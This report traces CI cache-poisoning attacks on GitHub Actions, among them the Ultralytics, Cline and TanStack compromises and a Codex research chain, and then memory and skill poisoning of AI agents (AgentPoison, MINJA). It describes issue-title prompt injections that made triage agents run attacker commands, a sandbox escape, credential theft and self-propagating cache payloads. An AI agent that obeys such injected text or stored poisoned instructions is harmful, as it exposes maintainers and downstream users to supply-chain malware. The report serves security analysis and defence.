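Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no provenance and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen token. PyPI expects such uploads to become easier to block once installation tools know which packages should have provenance and refuse versions without it. However, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that only 9% of the most downloaded packages provided it for their latest release at the time.

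Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, wrote that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff, an engineer who had investigated the incident, objected that nobody had bypassed anything. The records were correct, and their signed times and source references had helped to confirm the cache theory. He was right, but a user who checked the provenance of 8.3.41 before installing it would have found it valid. The records helped investigators because people already knew that something was wrong.

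Woodruff considered the project lucky that the attacker had chosen a cryptocurrency miner, which is easy to notice. A program that quietly copied passwords might have gone undetected for much longer. Khan had described how investigators of such an attack could find clean code and normal logs. The machine would be gone, and GitHub might have deleted the poisoned cache entry days before anyone looked for it.

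### An entry that renews itself

The second bad Ultralytics release interested Khan because a new build on a new machine had brought the malicious code back. He wondered whether a program could persist in the cache indefinitely. His *Cacheract* presents a demonstration tool that does this on GitHub's hosted machines.

The attack starts when a stranger's code runs in the default branch's context. The tool saves an archive containing a copy of itself under a key that another job is likely to request. When that job restores the archive, the copy runs, collects whatever secrets it can find, and looks for more cache entries to fill, putting a new copy in each. GitHub then destroys the machine as usual, but the copies remain in the cache, where later jobs can restore them.

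The attacker only needs to get in once, because the program will keep spreading through jobs whose only flaw is that they use the cache, even after the maintainers close the pull request and repair the workflow that let it in. Khan estimated that the program could survive for months if some job used an infected entry at least every seven days and GitHub didn't evict that entry. Deleting a single infected entry isn't enough, since there may be copies under other keys. In 2026 researchers tested whether skills in an agent's library could copy themselves in a similar way.

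Khan showed the whole sequence in a test repository he had set up. A stranger's pull request planted the program, which later reached a release job that used a cache for its libraries. The published package contained a file that was not in the source, but its provenance pointed to a clean commit. GitHub's late 2024 change did not stop the program because it did all its work inside running jobs.

Khan used the tool on a real project in December 2025, when the Angular team added a test workflow to one of its supporting repositories that only printed details about each pull request. The workflow had no secrets and a read-only token, but it treated the branch name as part of a command, as the Ultralytics workflow had. By then GitHub had begun evicting excess cache entries immediately, which allowed Khan to clear and replace entries within one run. The next day a scheduled job that updates dependencies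 restored one of his entries and sent him the access token of Angular's bot account.

Khan stopped there because going further would have meant altering Angular itself. The bot's token could not change code in the main repository, but he argued that an attacker could have used it to alter one of the bot's pull requests after the maintainers had approved it, since Angular's rules let the bot's approvals stand after such a change. If a maintainer then merged the pull request, the attacker could have obtained administrator access. Khan had reasoned through these later steps but not tested them, and they depended on a person not noticing the change. Google found the argument convincing and paid him $31,337, compared with $1,000 for the earlier Angular report.

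### SLSA's isolation rules

SLSA, the set of supply-chain guidelines, had a rule against cache poisoning before Khan published his research. SLSA's *Build* requires provenance at Level 1. At Level 2, it requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign that provenance, which protects a package against tampering after the build. Level 3 adds protection during the build, when the Ultralytics attacker interfered.

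Besides ephemeral environments and protection against cache poisoning, the current version of the specification, 1.2, requires a Level 3 platform to guarantee that:

- no build can reach the platform's own secrets, such as the key that signs provenance;
- builds running at the same time cannot influence each other;
- outsiders cannot influence a build through a service that the platform opens, unless the provenance records every such interaction.

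Version 1.2 also keeps the same-output test for caches in the wording Khan quoted in 2024, so the standard has not become stricter since then.

Whether a project meets this test depends on how the platform controls the cache, because the guarantee has to cover entries that a hostile build might write later. Building once with the cache and once without it can't show that the project meets it, since the two results would match whenever the cache happened to be clean. Taken literally, the sentence is also too strict, because many builds produce slightly different files each time even without a cache, for instance by recording the current time.

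Comparing outputs can still help catch a particular bad release. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) proposes that independent groups rebuild packages from the same source on their own machines. They don't share the original project's cache, so a poisoned release would differ from their version. This works only for projects whose builds normally produce identical files, and someone has to pay for building everything twice.

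SLSA recommends isolating cache entries between runs, ideally with a key that covers everything that went into the build, including indirect dependencies. A more complete key would prevent many accidental mix-ups, but it would not have stopped Khan as long as the job that saved an entry could choose the key. The platform would have to compute the key itself or restrict who can write to the cache. SLSA also advises anyone assessing a build platform to ask how its caches get filled and how it validates their contents before use. GitHub states in its documentation that cache contents "are not signed or verified".

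Khan concluded in 2024 that a GitHub release build that uses the cache could not meet Level 3. To show this, he published a small program with signed provenance from GitHub's new attestation service. Its source code was written to print "Hello, World!", but the finished program printed something else. The workflow followed nearly all the usual advice, including using a fresh machine and a short-lived publishing credential. Its one weakness was a standard tool for setting up the Go programming language, which began using the cache by default in version 4. Maintainers could therefore have a cache in their release build without having decided to add one.

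The SLSA project reached a similar conclusion about GitHub's platform in May 2026, after attackers had used the cache to publish malicious TanStack packages. Some reports had said the packages had Level 3 provenance. SLSA replied that the provenance was genuine but the platform that generated it had not met Level 3's isolation rules. GitHub offers a route to Level 3 in which developers hand the build to a shared workflow they don't write themselves. SLSA notes that this moves the trust to whoever controls the shared workflow.

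Even Level 3 guarantees only that a well-intentioned build will run securely. A project can still use a self-hosted runner outside the platform's protection, or a trigger that gives strangers' code too much access.

Khan advised maintainers to use caches for tests but not for release builds. PyPI also recommends avoiding shared caches when building and publishing releases. Few projects seem to have taken the advice. *zizmor*, Woodruff's tool for finding risky workflows, flagged possible cache poisoning in 15,371 repositories behind PyPI packages, according to *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026). That is an upper limit, because the tool can't detect every setting that might block an attack. Only two of the 49 published security advisories for GitHub's reusable workflow components concerned cache poisoning.

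## 2025 and 2026: AI agents in CI, real attacks and new cache rules

GitHub's cache became easier to poison in late 2025, when GitHub began deleting excess entries immediately and some projects had AI agents answer strangers' messages inside their CI systems. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding tool, and in May an attacker used the cache to publish malicious versions of TanStack's packages. GitHub then changed who can write to the cache.

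### Faster evictions

Since late 2024, attackers had been able to write to GitHub's cache only while a job was running. GitHub removed entries above the 10 GB limit only about once a day, so an attacker whose job ended before the next clean-up had to break in again to save the poisoned entries.

On 20 November 2025, GitHub began removing cache entries as soon as new ones pushed the total over the storage limit, according to Khan in *Clinejection* (2026). It removed the least recently used entries first. Owners could pay for more space.

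Suppose the three maintainers' cache contains 2 GB of entries. An attacker's job uploads 8 GB of junk, which fills the cache to its 10 GB limit. Each further upload pushes out one of the maintainers' entries, because they are older than the junk. After about 10 GB of junk, all the maintainers' entries are gone, and the same job can save its own archives under their keys before it ends. Khan found that this takes minutes. He automated it in his Cacheract tool in December and used it in several reports to projects.

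### Cline's issue-triage agent

Cline runs inside code editors and had announced its five millionth installation by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow to handle issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's GitHub page. Whenever someone opened an issue, the workflow started Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which read the issue, looked through the code and wrote a first response. The maintainers let any GitHub user trigger the workflow and gave Claude a tool for running commands on the runner.

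The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions. A stranger could write a title that looked like an error message and told Claude to install a package before continuing. Installing a package can run code that comes with it before Claude has a chance to read that code.

This required less of an attacker than the pull request attacks of earlier years. In 2023, Khan had to get a typo fix merged to get access to GitHub's own runners, but here a single sentence was enough. The maintainers also would not see any suspicious code in a pull request.

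The maintainers had limited the workflow in other ways. Its token could read the repository and write to issues but could not change code, and the only secret the workflow could access directly was the key for using Claude. But the workflow ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night.

That nightly job restored its libraries from the cache using a key computed from the lockfile, as the three maintainers' release job did. It also held the credentials for publishing to npm and to two catalogues of editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Cline's production release job sensibly did not use the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly credentials could also publish production versions. The two catalogues tie a credential to a publisher, and Cline published the nightly and production versions of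 its extension under the same publisher. npm can limit a credential to one package, but Cline used the same package for both releases.

### A report, a disclosure and the wrong token

Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer a week later, tried to reach the chief executive on 18 January and sent another email on 7 February. The only reply he got was a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes. It also removed the cache from the workflows that held publishing credentials.

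Cline began replacing its credentials the same day, because closing the way in does not cancel credentials already stolen. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and he passed it on. Cline told him the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, checked every release since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones.

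Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that staff had checked their work on npm's organisation-wide token page, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed token was still active.

On 17 February someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was a step that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. About eight hours later, Cline released a clean version and revoked the right token. By then users had downloaded the altered version roughly 4,000 times, according to figures from the security company StepSecurity, cited in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The Cline extensions for code editors were unaffected.

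Cline called the added step benign because OpenClaw is legitimate software. That seems generous, since the users had not asked for an agent on their computers and whoever had the token could just as easily have installed a password stealer.

### How much of the Cline attack is certain

There is good but incomplete evidence that the attack went from the triage agent through the cache to the publishing credentials. The Hacker News (2026) overstated that evidence when it wrote that "this is exactly what happened".

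Khan demonstrated the first step on a copy of Cline's repository. He ran the triage workflow there with his own Claude key, and Claude executed his planted command in every attempt. He did not poison Cline's real cache or take its credentials. He based his case for the later steps on Cline's public workflow files and his experience with other projects' caches.

Khan inferred from logs that somebody else had gone further and poisoned the cache, possibly with his own tool, Cacheract. Several of Cline's nightly release runs failed between 31 January and 3 February. In those runs, a routine clean-up step at the end of the job had failed without printing anything, which is extremely rare in normal use but happens when Cacheract doesn't install itself properly. A cache entry also seemed to have lacked the libraries it should have contained. Khan could not tell whether the attacker had got in through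 the triage agent, although he thought it was the most obvious way. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) identifies issue 8904 as the entry point because its title contained a prompt injection.

Cline confirmed that any GitHub user could have made Claude run commands, that the triage workflow shared a cache with the nightly job, and that the token used on 17 February was the one it had failed to revoke. But it described the cache poisoning only as something an attacker could do. The AI Incident Database entry is also tentative, describing an unknown actor who "reportedly exploited" the two weaknesses.

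The full chain is still the most likely explanation, because the failed runs, the anonymous email and the working token fit together well. If Khan read the logs correctly, someone had already gotten into the cache about a week before he published, so his disclosure probably didn't cause the theft. His tool may have made the theft easier, just as his demonstration code had helped the Ultralytics attacker.

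### TanStack

On 10 May 2026, an attacker forked the main repository of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and gave the fork an unrelated name to make it harder to find. The next morning the attacker opened a pull request. TanStack's ordinary test workflow waited for a collaborator's approval, which never came. But another workflow, which measured how a change affected the size of the finished code, started immediately. It used GitHub's special pull request trigger, which doesn't require approval.

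TanStack's *Postmortem*, written by Tanner Linsley, gives the times in UTC:

| Time on 11 May | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:11 | The size workflow begins building the attacker's code |
| 11:29 | The job saves a 1.1 GB archive to the default branch's cache, under the key that the release job will request |
| 11:31 | The attacker removes all the changes from the pull request and closes it |
| 19:15 | A maintainer merges an unrelated fix, which starts the release workflow |
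| 19:16 | A second merge starts another release run, which restores the same archive |
| 19:20–19:26 | The two runs publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each |

Throughout the afternoon, the pull request showed as closed, with no changes in it. But the archive stayed in the cache for almost eight hours, until the release job restored it on a new machine, where the build ran the attacker's code.

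The code broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. But the release job had permission to request short-lived publishing credentials, and the attacker's code obtained one and uploaded the packages itself. The attacker didn't need to steal a maintainer's npm token. When someone installed one of the packages, the malware searched their computer for cloud, GitHub and other credentials. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them.

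An outside researcher reported the attack less than half an hour after the last upload. TanStack had no alerts of its own for unexpected releases. Linsley thought the project was lucky that the code had broken the tests, because a more careful attacker could have stayed hidden for hours longer. Removing the packages was slow because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on. TanStack could only mark the versions as deprecated and ask npm to delete the files, and people could still install them in the meantime.

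That evening TanStack deleted every cache entry in all its repositories. Linsley then moved the size workflow to the ordinary pull request trigger and changed the cache keys about an hour later, according to SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*.

Anyone who read TanStack's public workflow files could have seen the weakness. Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company's automated tool, Depi, found the whole chain on 16 April, 25 days before the attack. Depi flagged that one workflow ran strangers' code in the default branch's context and shared a cache with another workflow that could publish. Lupin & Holmes sells Depi and so has an interest in the story, but the claim is plausible. Khan's tool had been flagging the same combination since 2024.

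### Why a read-only token did not prevent the write

The developer who wrote TanStack's size workflow tried to make it safe by running an outside contributor's code in one job and posting the result as a comment from another. According to a note in the file, the first job should remain untrusted, with read-only permissions.

Those permissions don't cover the credential for saving cache entries, as Khan had shown two years earlier. The job could therefore replace the libraries that the next release would use, even though it could not change TanStack's source code.

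The attacker may not have needed to contact the cache server. GitHub's standard cache component automatically saves the listed folder when a job ends. According to Linsley, the hostile code altered files in that folder, and the component then uploaded them under the project's own key. He still wanted to confirm from the job's logs that the workflow had called the component.

If he is right, stricter rules about keys would not have stopped the attack. TanStack's key came from the project's own formula and was correct. The attack would have worked just as well if GitHub's server had computed the key, because only the folder's contents were wrong.

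### Why true provenance gave no protection

The malicious packages had valid provenance linking them to TanStack's repository, default branch and release workflow. The provenance was accurate because the uploads came from that workflow while it was building reviewed code from that branch. Lupin & Holmes noted that standard integrity checks would not have flagged the packages.

Users check a package's provenance before installing it to find out whether anything has tampered with it. The provenance record showed where the source code came from and which workflow had processed it, but did not cover the 1.1 GB of libraries the workflow restored from the cache. SLSA's isolation rules are supposed to fill this gap, but GitHub's platform did not meet them.

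The npm registry also did not distinguish between the publishing step and other code in the same job. TanStack had configured npm to trust the release workflow, so npm accepted packages from any code in that workflow that could obtain the credential. Linsley suggested either returning to short-lived tokens with a manual review of each release or finding a way to detect uploads from an unexpected step.

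Both release runs failed, the first eight seconds after its packages began to appear on npm. If npm had waited for each run to succeed before accepting its packages, it would have rejected all 84 versions. But an attacker who knew about this simple check would take more care not to break the tests.

Cline switched its npm releases to short-lived credentials after its February incident, according to the advisory text published by Miggo. This was a good response, because someone had used a long-lived token eight days after Cline believed it had deleted it. TanStack already used short-lived credentials, but they didn't help because the attacker's code was running inside the job allowed to request them.

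### Safer checkout and read-only cache credentials

GitHub had left cache poisoning largely to developers since 2024. It made the first of three relevant changes five weeks after the TanStack attack.

On 18 June 2026, GitHub released a new version of its checkout component, which copies a repository's code onto the runner. The new version blocks fetching code from a fork's pull request when the workflow uses the special trigger or starts automatically after another workflow has handled a pull request. Developers who need the old behaviour can restore it with a setting whose name contains "unsafe" so that reviewers will notice it.

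TanStack's size workflow had requested the kind of code that the new version blocks. But it had also specified version 6.0.2 of the component, and GitHub's plan to extend the protection to older versions on 16 July covered only workflows that automatically follow a major version, such as version 6. Workflows that specify an exact version have to upgrade separately. Specifying exact versions is otherwise good security practice because it prevents automatic updates from installing a hijacked component. Some of the more careful projects may therefore have received this protection later than others.

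The change also blocks only some of the ways a workflow can run a stranger's code. A workflow can still download a pull request with ordinary Git commands or fetch code from an unrelated repository, and the component doesn't block comment-triggered workflows. The change would not have helped Cline, where the stranger's instructions arrived in an issue title.

The second change restricted writes to the cache. Since 26 June, GitHub has issued a read-only cache credential to workflows that run in the default branch's context and that someone other than a collaborator can trigger. Jobs in these workflows can still restore cached files. If they try to save any, the cache component logs a warning and the job continues. Jobs started by a schedule, a push or a collaborator's manual launch can still write to the default branch's cache.

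This is a much stronger measure because it applies however the stranger's code got into the job. The special trigger and newly opened issues both meet GitHub's two criteria, so neither TanStack's size workflow nor Cline's triage agent could now save an entry that a release job would restore. GitHub's server builds the limit into the credential it issues, so an attacker who takes complete control of the runner still can't use that credential to save anything.

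The drawback for developers is small. A project that used one of these jobs to fill its cache has to save the cache from another workflow instead, such as one that runs after each push.

### The cache-mode setting

In September GitHub added `cache-mode`, which Gooding (2026) described in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* as a least-privilege control for the cache. Developers can use it to limit a job's cache access beyond the automatic rule. It appears to cover both reading and writing, so a maintainer could prevent a release job from using the cache at all.

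When GitHub asked for feedback on cache isolation, one commenter warned that a nightly build would probably still have permission to write to the cache and could poison it for a release build. The commenter wanted GitHub to advise against using cached files in publishing jobs. Khan and PyPI had been giving the same advice since 2024.

The three changes map onto the four conditions as follows:

| Change | Condition it weakens | What it leaves open |
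|---|---|---|
| Safer checkout (18 June) | A low-trust run can write to the store, because fewer strangers get their code into the default branch's context | Other ways of fetching code, triggers such as comments and issues, older versions of the component |
| Read-only cache credentials (26 June) | A low-trust run can write to the store | Trusted triggers that process strangers' text, caches outside the default branch |
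| `cache-mode` (September) | A low-trust run can write to the store, or a trusted run reads the entry, depending on how developers use it | Any job that nobody has restricted |

None of these changes makes entries expire sooner or checks what is inside an archive. A release job that restores a cache still accepts the contents without checking who produced them. GitHub has mainly reduced the number of people who can put something harmful in the cache, which is probably the easiest of the four repairs for a service with so many existing workflows.

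### Gaps in the new rules

GitHub decides how far to trust a run by its trigger, which causes a problem when the run includes an AI agent. Suppose Cline's maintainers had scheduled their agent to go through the day's issues at midnight, instead of starting it for each new issue. Outsiders can't trigger a scheduled job, so GitHub would trust it to write to the default branch's cache. But the agent would still read the stranger's issue title and could follow the instructions in it.

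A conventional scheduled job can have a similar flaw if it inserts outside text into a command, but developers can usually avoid that by handling the text as data. An agent has to read the issue to do its job, and models do not reliably separate the text they should analyse from the instructions they should follow. Under this report's definitions, the midnight job is both a low-trust run and a trusted one. Limiting its cache access with `cache-mode` would help, but only if a developer thought to do so.

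The new credential rule also applies only to the default branch. Jobs for ordinary pull requests and releases can still save entries in their own areas of the cache. This gap is smaller because GitHub's older boundary between branches should keep those entries away from jobs on the default branch. But a project that publishes from another branch has to consider who can run jobs there.

GitHub announced the June change for github.com and for its Data Residency service, which stores customers' data in a chosen region, but did not mention the version that companies install on their own servers. Other companies sell faster caches for GitHub workflows and set their own access rules. One of them, Depot, let any repository in an organisation read entries saved by any other until September 2025, according to its *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository* (2025). A private project could therefore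 have restored files from a public one with much weaker controls.

An attacker may also not need the cache. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* describes another attack, from June 2026 or later, in which a public comment on a pull request let the attacker reach a release workflow that could publish directly. Ten malicious versions of the package appeared within 20 minutes. Rules about what passes between runs made no difference because the attacker got into the trusted run.

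It can be hard to find out afterwards who wrote to a cache. Khan had to interpret blank clean-up steps in Cline's logs. When Linsley published TanStack's account, he still didn't know whether the attacker had also poisoned a second group of cached libraries, or whether any job had used them. A signed record of which run saved each entry would have resolved much of this uncertainty. The release job could also have checked that record before restoring the archive.

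### OpenAI's Codex repository

In November 2026, Worty and Madder, two researchers at Depi, described a possible attack on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that resembled the one on Cline. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026) begins with a workflow that used Codex to suggest labels for new issues in Codex's own repository. In April, two months after Khan published the Cline case, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler* let any GitHub user start the workflow, and the workflow's token could only read the repository.

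A stranger could get the agent to run commands by opening an issue. The researchers escaped the sandbox meant to contain those commands and took the job's credentials from the runner. They then planned to poison the cache for a build job with more permissions, and from there gain the ability to publish the official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month.

The researchers don't say when they carried out this attack, so it's unclear whether it tested GitHub's new rules. The attack used a newly opened issue, a type of trigger that lost its write access on 26 June. The researchers wrote that they had joined forces six months earlier and that this was their first operation together, so they probably started in May or later, and the attack could have come before or after the rule took effect.

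If they did the work before 26 June, GitHub has since closed the route they used. If they did it later, the labelling job's cache credential would have been read-only, even when stolen from the runner, and they would have needed another job with permission to write to the cache. So the case doesn't show that the new rule failed or that it stopped a real attempt.

It is also unclear how much of the chain would have worked on OpenAI's repository. Worty and Madder wrote that they had been able to take control of the publishing pipeline for the real package. But Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a Russian news report on the research, wrote that the researchers had run the commands and extracted the credentials in their own test environment, and had not shown that they could release a malicious version. Their sandbox also allowed the agent to write files in its workspace,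 whereas OpenAI's public configuration was read-only. The escape may have depended on that difference.

GitHub's June rule would not have prevented the first part of the attack, because that part doesn't depend on the cache. A stranger's text could still have made the agent run commands that searched for credentials. The rule would only have limited what the attacker could do next.

OpenAI paid an initial bounty of $1,000, and the final assessment was still pending when Antipov wrote. The company replaced the agent with a simple request to a language model that has no tools for running commands, which labelling issues had never required. A stranger can still try to get the model to choose the wrong label.

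## 2023 to 2025: agents begin to keep their own tools and files

The agents that handled issues for Cline and OpenAI kept nothing of their own between tasks, so an attacker could affect a later run only through the CI system's cache. Other agents have had their own stores since 2023, when researchers built an agent that saved the programs it wrote while playing a video game. By the end of 2025, commercial agents were loading skills from folders, and some now also keep notes and files between tasks.

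### Voyager's skill library

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and turn them into better tools. The researchers did not retrain the model, so the agent kept what it learned in a skill library, in this case a growing collection of short programs.

The agent works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that the agent can probably manage next, such as making a stone shovel.
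2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. Its prompt includes the most relevant skills from the library and asks it to make the new program reusable.
3. The program runs in the game. Error messages go back to GPT-4 along with reports from the game, for instance that the agent needs two more planks, and GPT-4 revises the program.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 looks at the agent's state, including its inventory, and decides whether the task is complete. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it tries a different task.
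5. Once the second copy accepts the result, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a description of the program, and the agent saves the program under that description.

The library indexes each program by its description's embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a plan. The agent combines the plan with feedback from the game, computes an embedding of the result and retrieves the five skills whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. New programs can call old ones, so the agent can build complicated skills out of simple ones, but a mistake in an early skill can also end up in many later ones.

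To test the library, the researchers put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds in successful attempts:

| Task | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (one attempt failed) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

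A separate test measured how quickly the agent obtained better tools from the start of the game. The library made little difference early on. Stone tools took 11 rounds with it and 9 without, while iron tools took 21 rounds with it and 29 without. In this test, only the version with the library reached diamond tools, in one attempt out of three. Three attempts are too few to measure the benefit precisely, but it makes sense that a library would help more once it contains something to build on.

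Voyager's skill library also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which was popular at the time. AutoGPT failed all four tasks in the new world on its own, but completed three of them at least once when given the library. An agent can therefore use code that another agent wrote, and there is no obvious reason this would be less true of harmful code.

Voyager discovered 73% fewer items without the check it ran before saving a skill. But the second copy of GPT-4 that did the checking judged only whether the task had succeeded, and it was sometimes wrong. A program that made the shovel and also did something else would have passed, just as the altered library in the three maintainers' folder did everything the original did. This hardly mattered in 2023, because the agent played in a simulated world where no stranger was trying to influence it.

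### Skills as folders

Later coding agents used the same loop for real software. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes self-evolving agents, which add to or rewrite their own skills from experience. For each task, they retrieve the most similar skills, decide whether to reuse one or write a new one, and store anything new for later.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (October 2025) introduced a simpler format that people could write by hand. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which has a name and description at the top and instructions below. The folder can also hold reference documents and scripts. When a session starts, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill. If a skill seems relevant, the agent reads its instructions, and it opens the other files only when needed.

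Anthropic's example is a skill for working with PDF documents. It has a separate file about filling in forms and a script that lists a document's form fields. Claude can run the script without reading it, which saves space in its context (the text it can consider at one time), but Claude may then never see what the script does.

Anthropic advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to check the files of any others, particularly for code or instructions that connect to outside servers. This advice is sensible for a skill downloaded from a stranger but less helpful for one that the user's own agent wrote after reading a stranger's website. Anthropic already suggested asking Claude to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, and it hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

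Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026, according to Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*. They note that a person still writes each skill in most deployments, and that the standard covers how to package and load skills, but not how to verify them or manage their versions.

Chalef and colleagues work for Zep AI, which sells a service that writes skills automatically from records of an agent's past work. One model drafts a skill, another compares the draft with the records, and conventional software then checks and scans it. The service learns only from attempts with verified outcomes, and an agent's own report of success doesn't count as verification. The service can confirm who verified an outcome, but not whether the verification was correct.

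Zep tested this by having a strong model solve tasks and giving the resulting skills to three weaker models. The weaker models' pass rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points, mostly on tasks the strong model had already solved. The main benchmarks did not test whether the skills helped with new tasks, so they are better evidence that remembering a solution helps than that general experience does.

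### Notes and workspaces in products

An agent that works on someone's computer has a persistent workspace even if nobody designed one, because its files are still there the next day. Several products now also let the agent keep notes for itself.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with an empty context and then loads instruction files that people have written. In local sessions, it also has "auto memory" on by default, which lets Claude choose what to save in notes about the user's preferences, corrections and current projects. At the start of each later session in the same repository, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the notes' index, whichever is less. It deletes session transcripts after a set period, but the notes remain until the user or Claude edits or deletes them.

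The cloud version is closer to a hosted CI runner. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that each session gets a new virtual machine and a fresh copy of the repository. The machine doesn't have notes from the user's computer or packages that Claude installed in earlier sessions, but it does have any skills and instruction files that the team has committed to the repository. Anthropic also saves a snapshot of the disk after the user's setup script runs, and reuses it for about seven days. The script finishes before Claude starts, so a misled agent can't alter the snapshot. But if the script downloaded a malicious package, every new machine would have it until the snapshot was rebuilt.

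Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar split in the cloud. It runs in isolated containers, and OpenAI removes the secrets used during setup before the agent begins work. The containers aren't always new, because their state after setup can be cached for up to 12 hours, according to the developer's guide *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026).

Codex can also keep notes on the user's computer if the user turns this on. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex turns useful parts of past conversations into files in the background and removes secrets from them. Removing secrets protects the user's passwords if someone reads the notes, but it does not prevent Codex from saving a false note.

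OpenAI extended the feature in April 2026 with Chronicle, which builds memories from what is on the user's screen. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* warned that text on the screen could contain a prompt injection. While running, Chronicle deletes screen captures after six hours, but the notes made from them are separate files. A user who later finds a strange note may therefore be unable to trace it to the email or web page it came from.

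OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on users' computers, keeps a folder of skills, a file of learned facts, and several files describing its personality, its owner and its working rules (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Your Agent, Their Asset*). It loads these files in every session and updates them itself. It also has full access to its owner's computer and can connect to email and payment accounts.

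Cloud agents may also start to keep more tools and files between tasks. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Ona, a company that provides cloud workspaces for developers. *OpenAI Acquires Ona (Formerly Gitpod)* (Vaughan, 2026) connects the purchase to tasks that take hours or days, which are awkward to run on a laptop that someone might close. A workspace that lasts for one long task doesn't have to be reused for the next, but reusing it would be convenient.

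### AgentPoison and MINJA

Before most of these products existed, researchers had shown that attackers could poison an agent's memory. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker can add a few records directly to the memory. The attacker uses an optimisation program to find a trigger phrase whose embedding is far from those of ordinary requests, and includes it in the planted records. When a user's request contains the phrase, the agent retrieves those records and copies the harmful action they describe, such as a sudden stop by a self-driving car. Requests without the phrase work almost exactly as before. In tests on agents for driving, question answering and medical records, the agents retrieved the planted records 82% of the time and the attack succeeded from start to finish 63% of the time, even though the records made up less than 0.1% of the memory.

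That attacker needs a lot of access and some way to get the trigger phrase into another person's request. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack with neither requirement, in which the attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions. With a medical agent, the attacker asks about one patient and adds a false remark that this patient's data is now stored under another patient's name. The agent uses the remark in its reasoning and saves the exchange as an example for later. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the remark each time, until the saved question looks ordinary but the saved reasoning still switches the patients. When someone else asks about the first patient, the agent may follow the example and return the wrong prescription.

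On average, MINJA got its records into memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the harmful reasoning in 76.8%. The tests used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. The attack requires all users to share one memory, which Dong and colleagues considered common. Separate memories for each user would block it unless the attacker took over the victim's account.

### Comparing a library with a cache

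GitHub's cache finds an entry by its key or by the beginning of its key, so an attacker who wants to poison it has to predict the key and may have to force out the genuine entry. In a skill library that searches by similarity, a harmful skill can sit beside the genuine ones and only needs a description close enough to the task to be among the top results. The attacker can therefore target a whole category of work without knowing the exact requests, although the agent may still pick a different skill.

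This also makes the damage harder to trace. A maintainer can read the workflow files to find which jobs would request a poisoned key, but nobody can list every future task that might retrieve a particular skill. Some products don't use embeddings. Zep's service searches for matching words, and Claude chooses from descriptions it has already loaded. Their results may be easier to explain, but an attacker can still write an appealing description.

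The stores also differ in how long they keep entries. GitHub deletes a cache entry that no job has used for seven days. Claude Code's notes don't expire. *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that drops memories from the consolidation process after 30 days without use. A poisoned note that is relevant to the user's daily work may never expire under a rule based on use, just as Khan's program could survive in a cache that some job kept using.

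A cache returns the same bytes that a job saved, so investigators can search for an identical file, but agents often rewrite what they store. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls and followed them through five memory systems, all of which were vulnerable in tests with 2026 models. To find the planted text in memory, they had to look for exact copies, reworded versions and fragments that kept only part of the meaning. They also distinguished sessions that retrieved the original entry from those that retrieved entries derived from it, which would remain if the original were deleted.

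Anthropic is previewing a feature called "dreams", in which Claude cleans up duplicates and contradictions in a memory store, according to Vectorize's *Claude Code Memory*. This could remove a false note, but it could also merge the note with a genuine one, making the false information harder to recognise.

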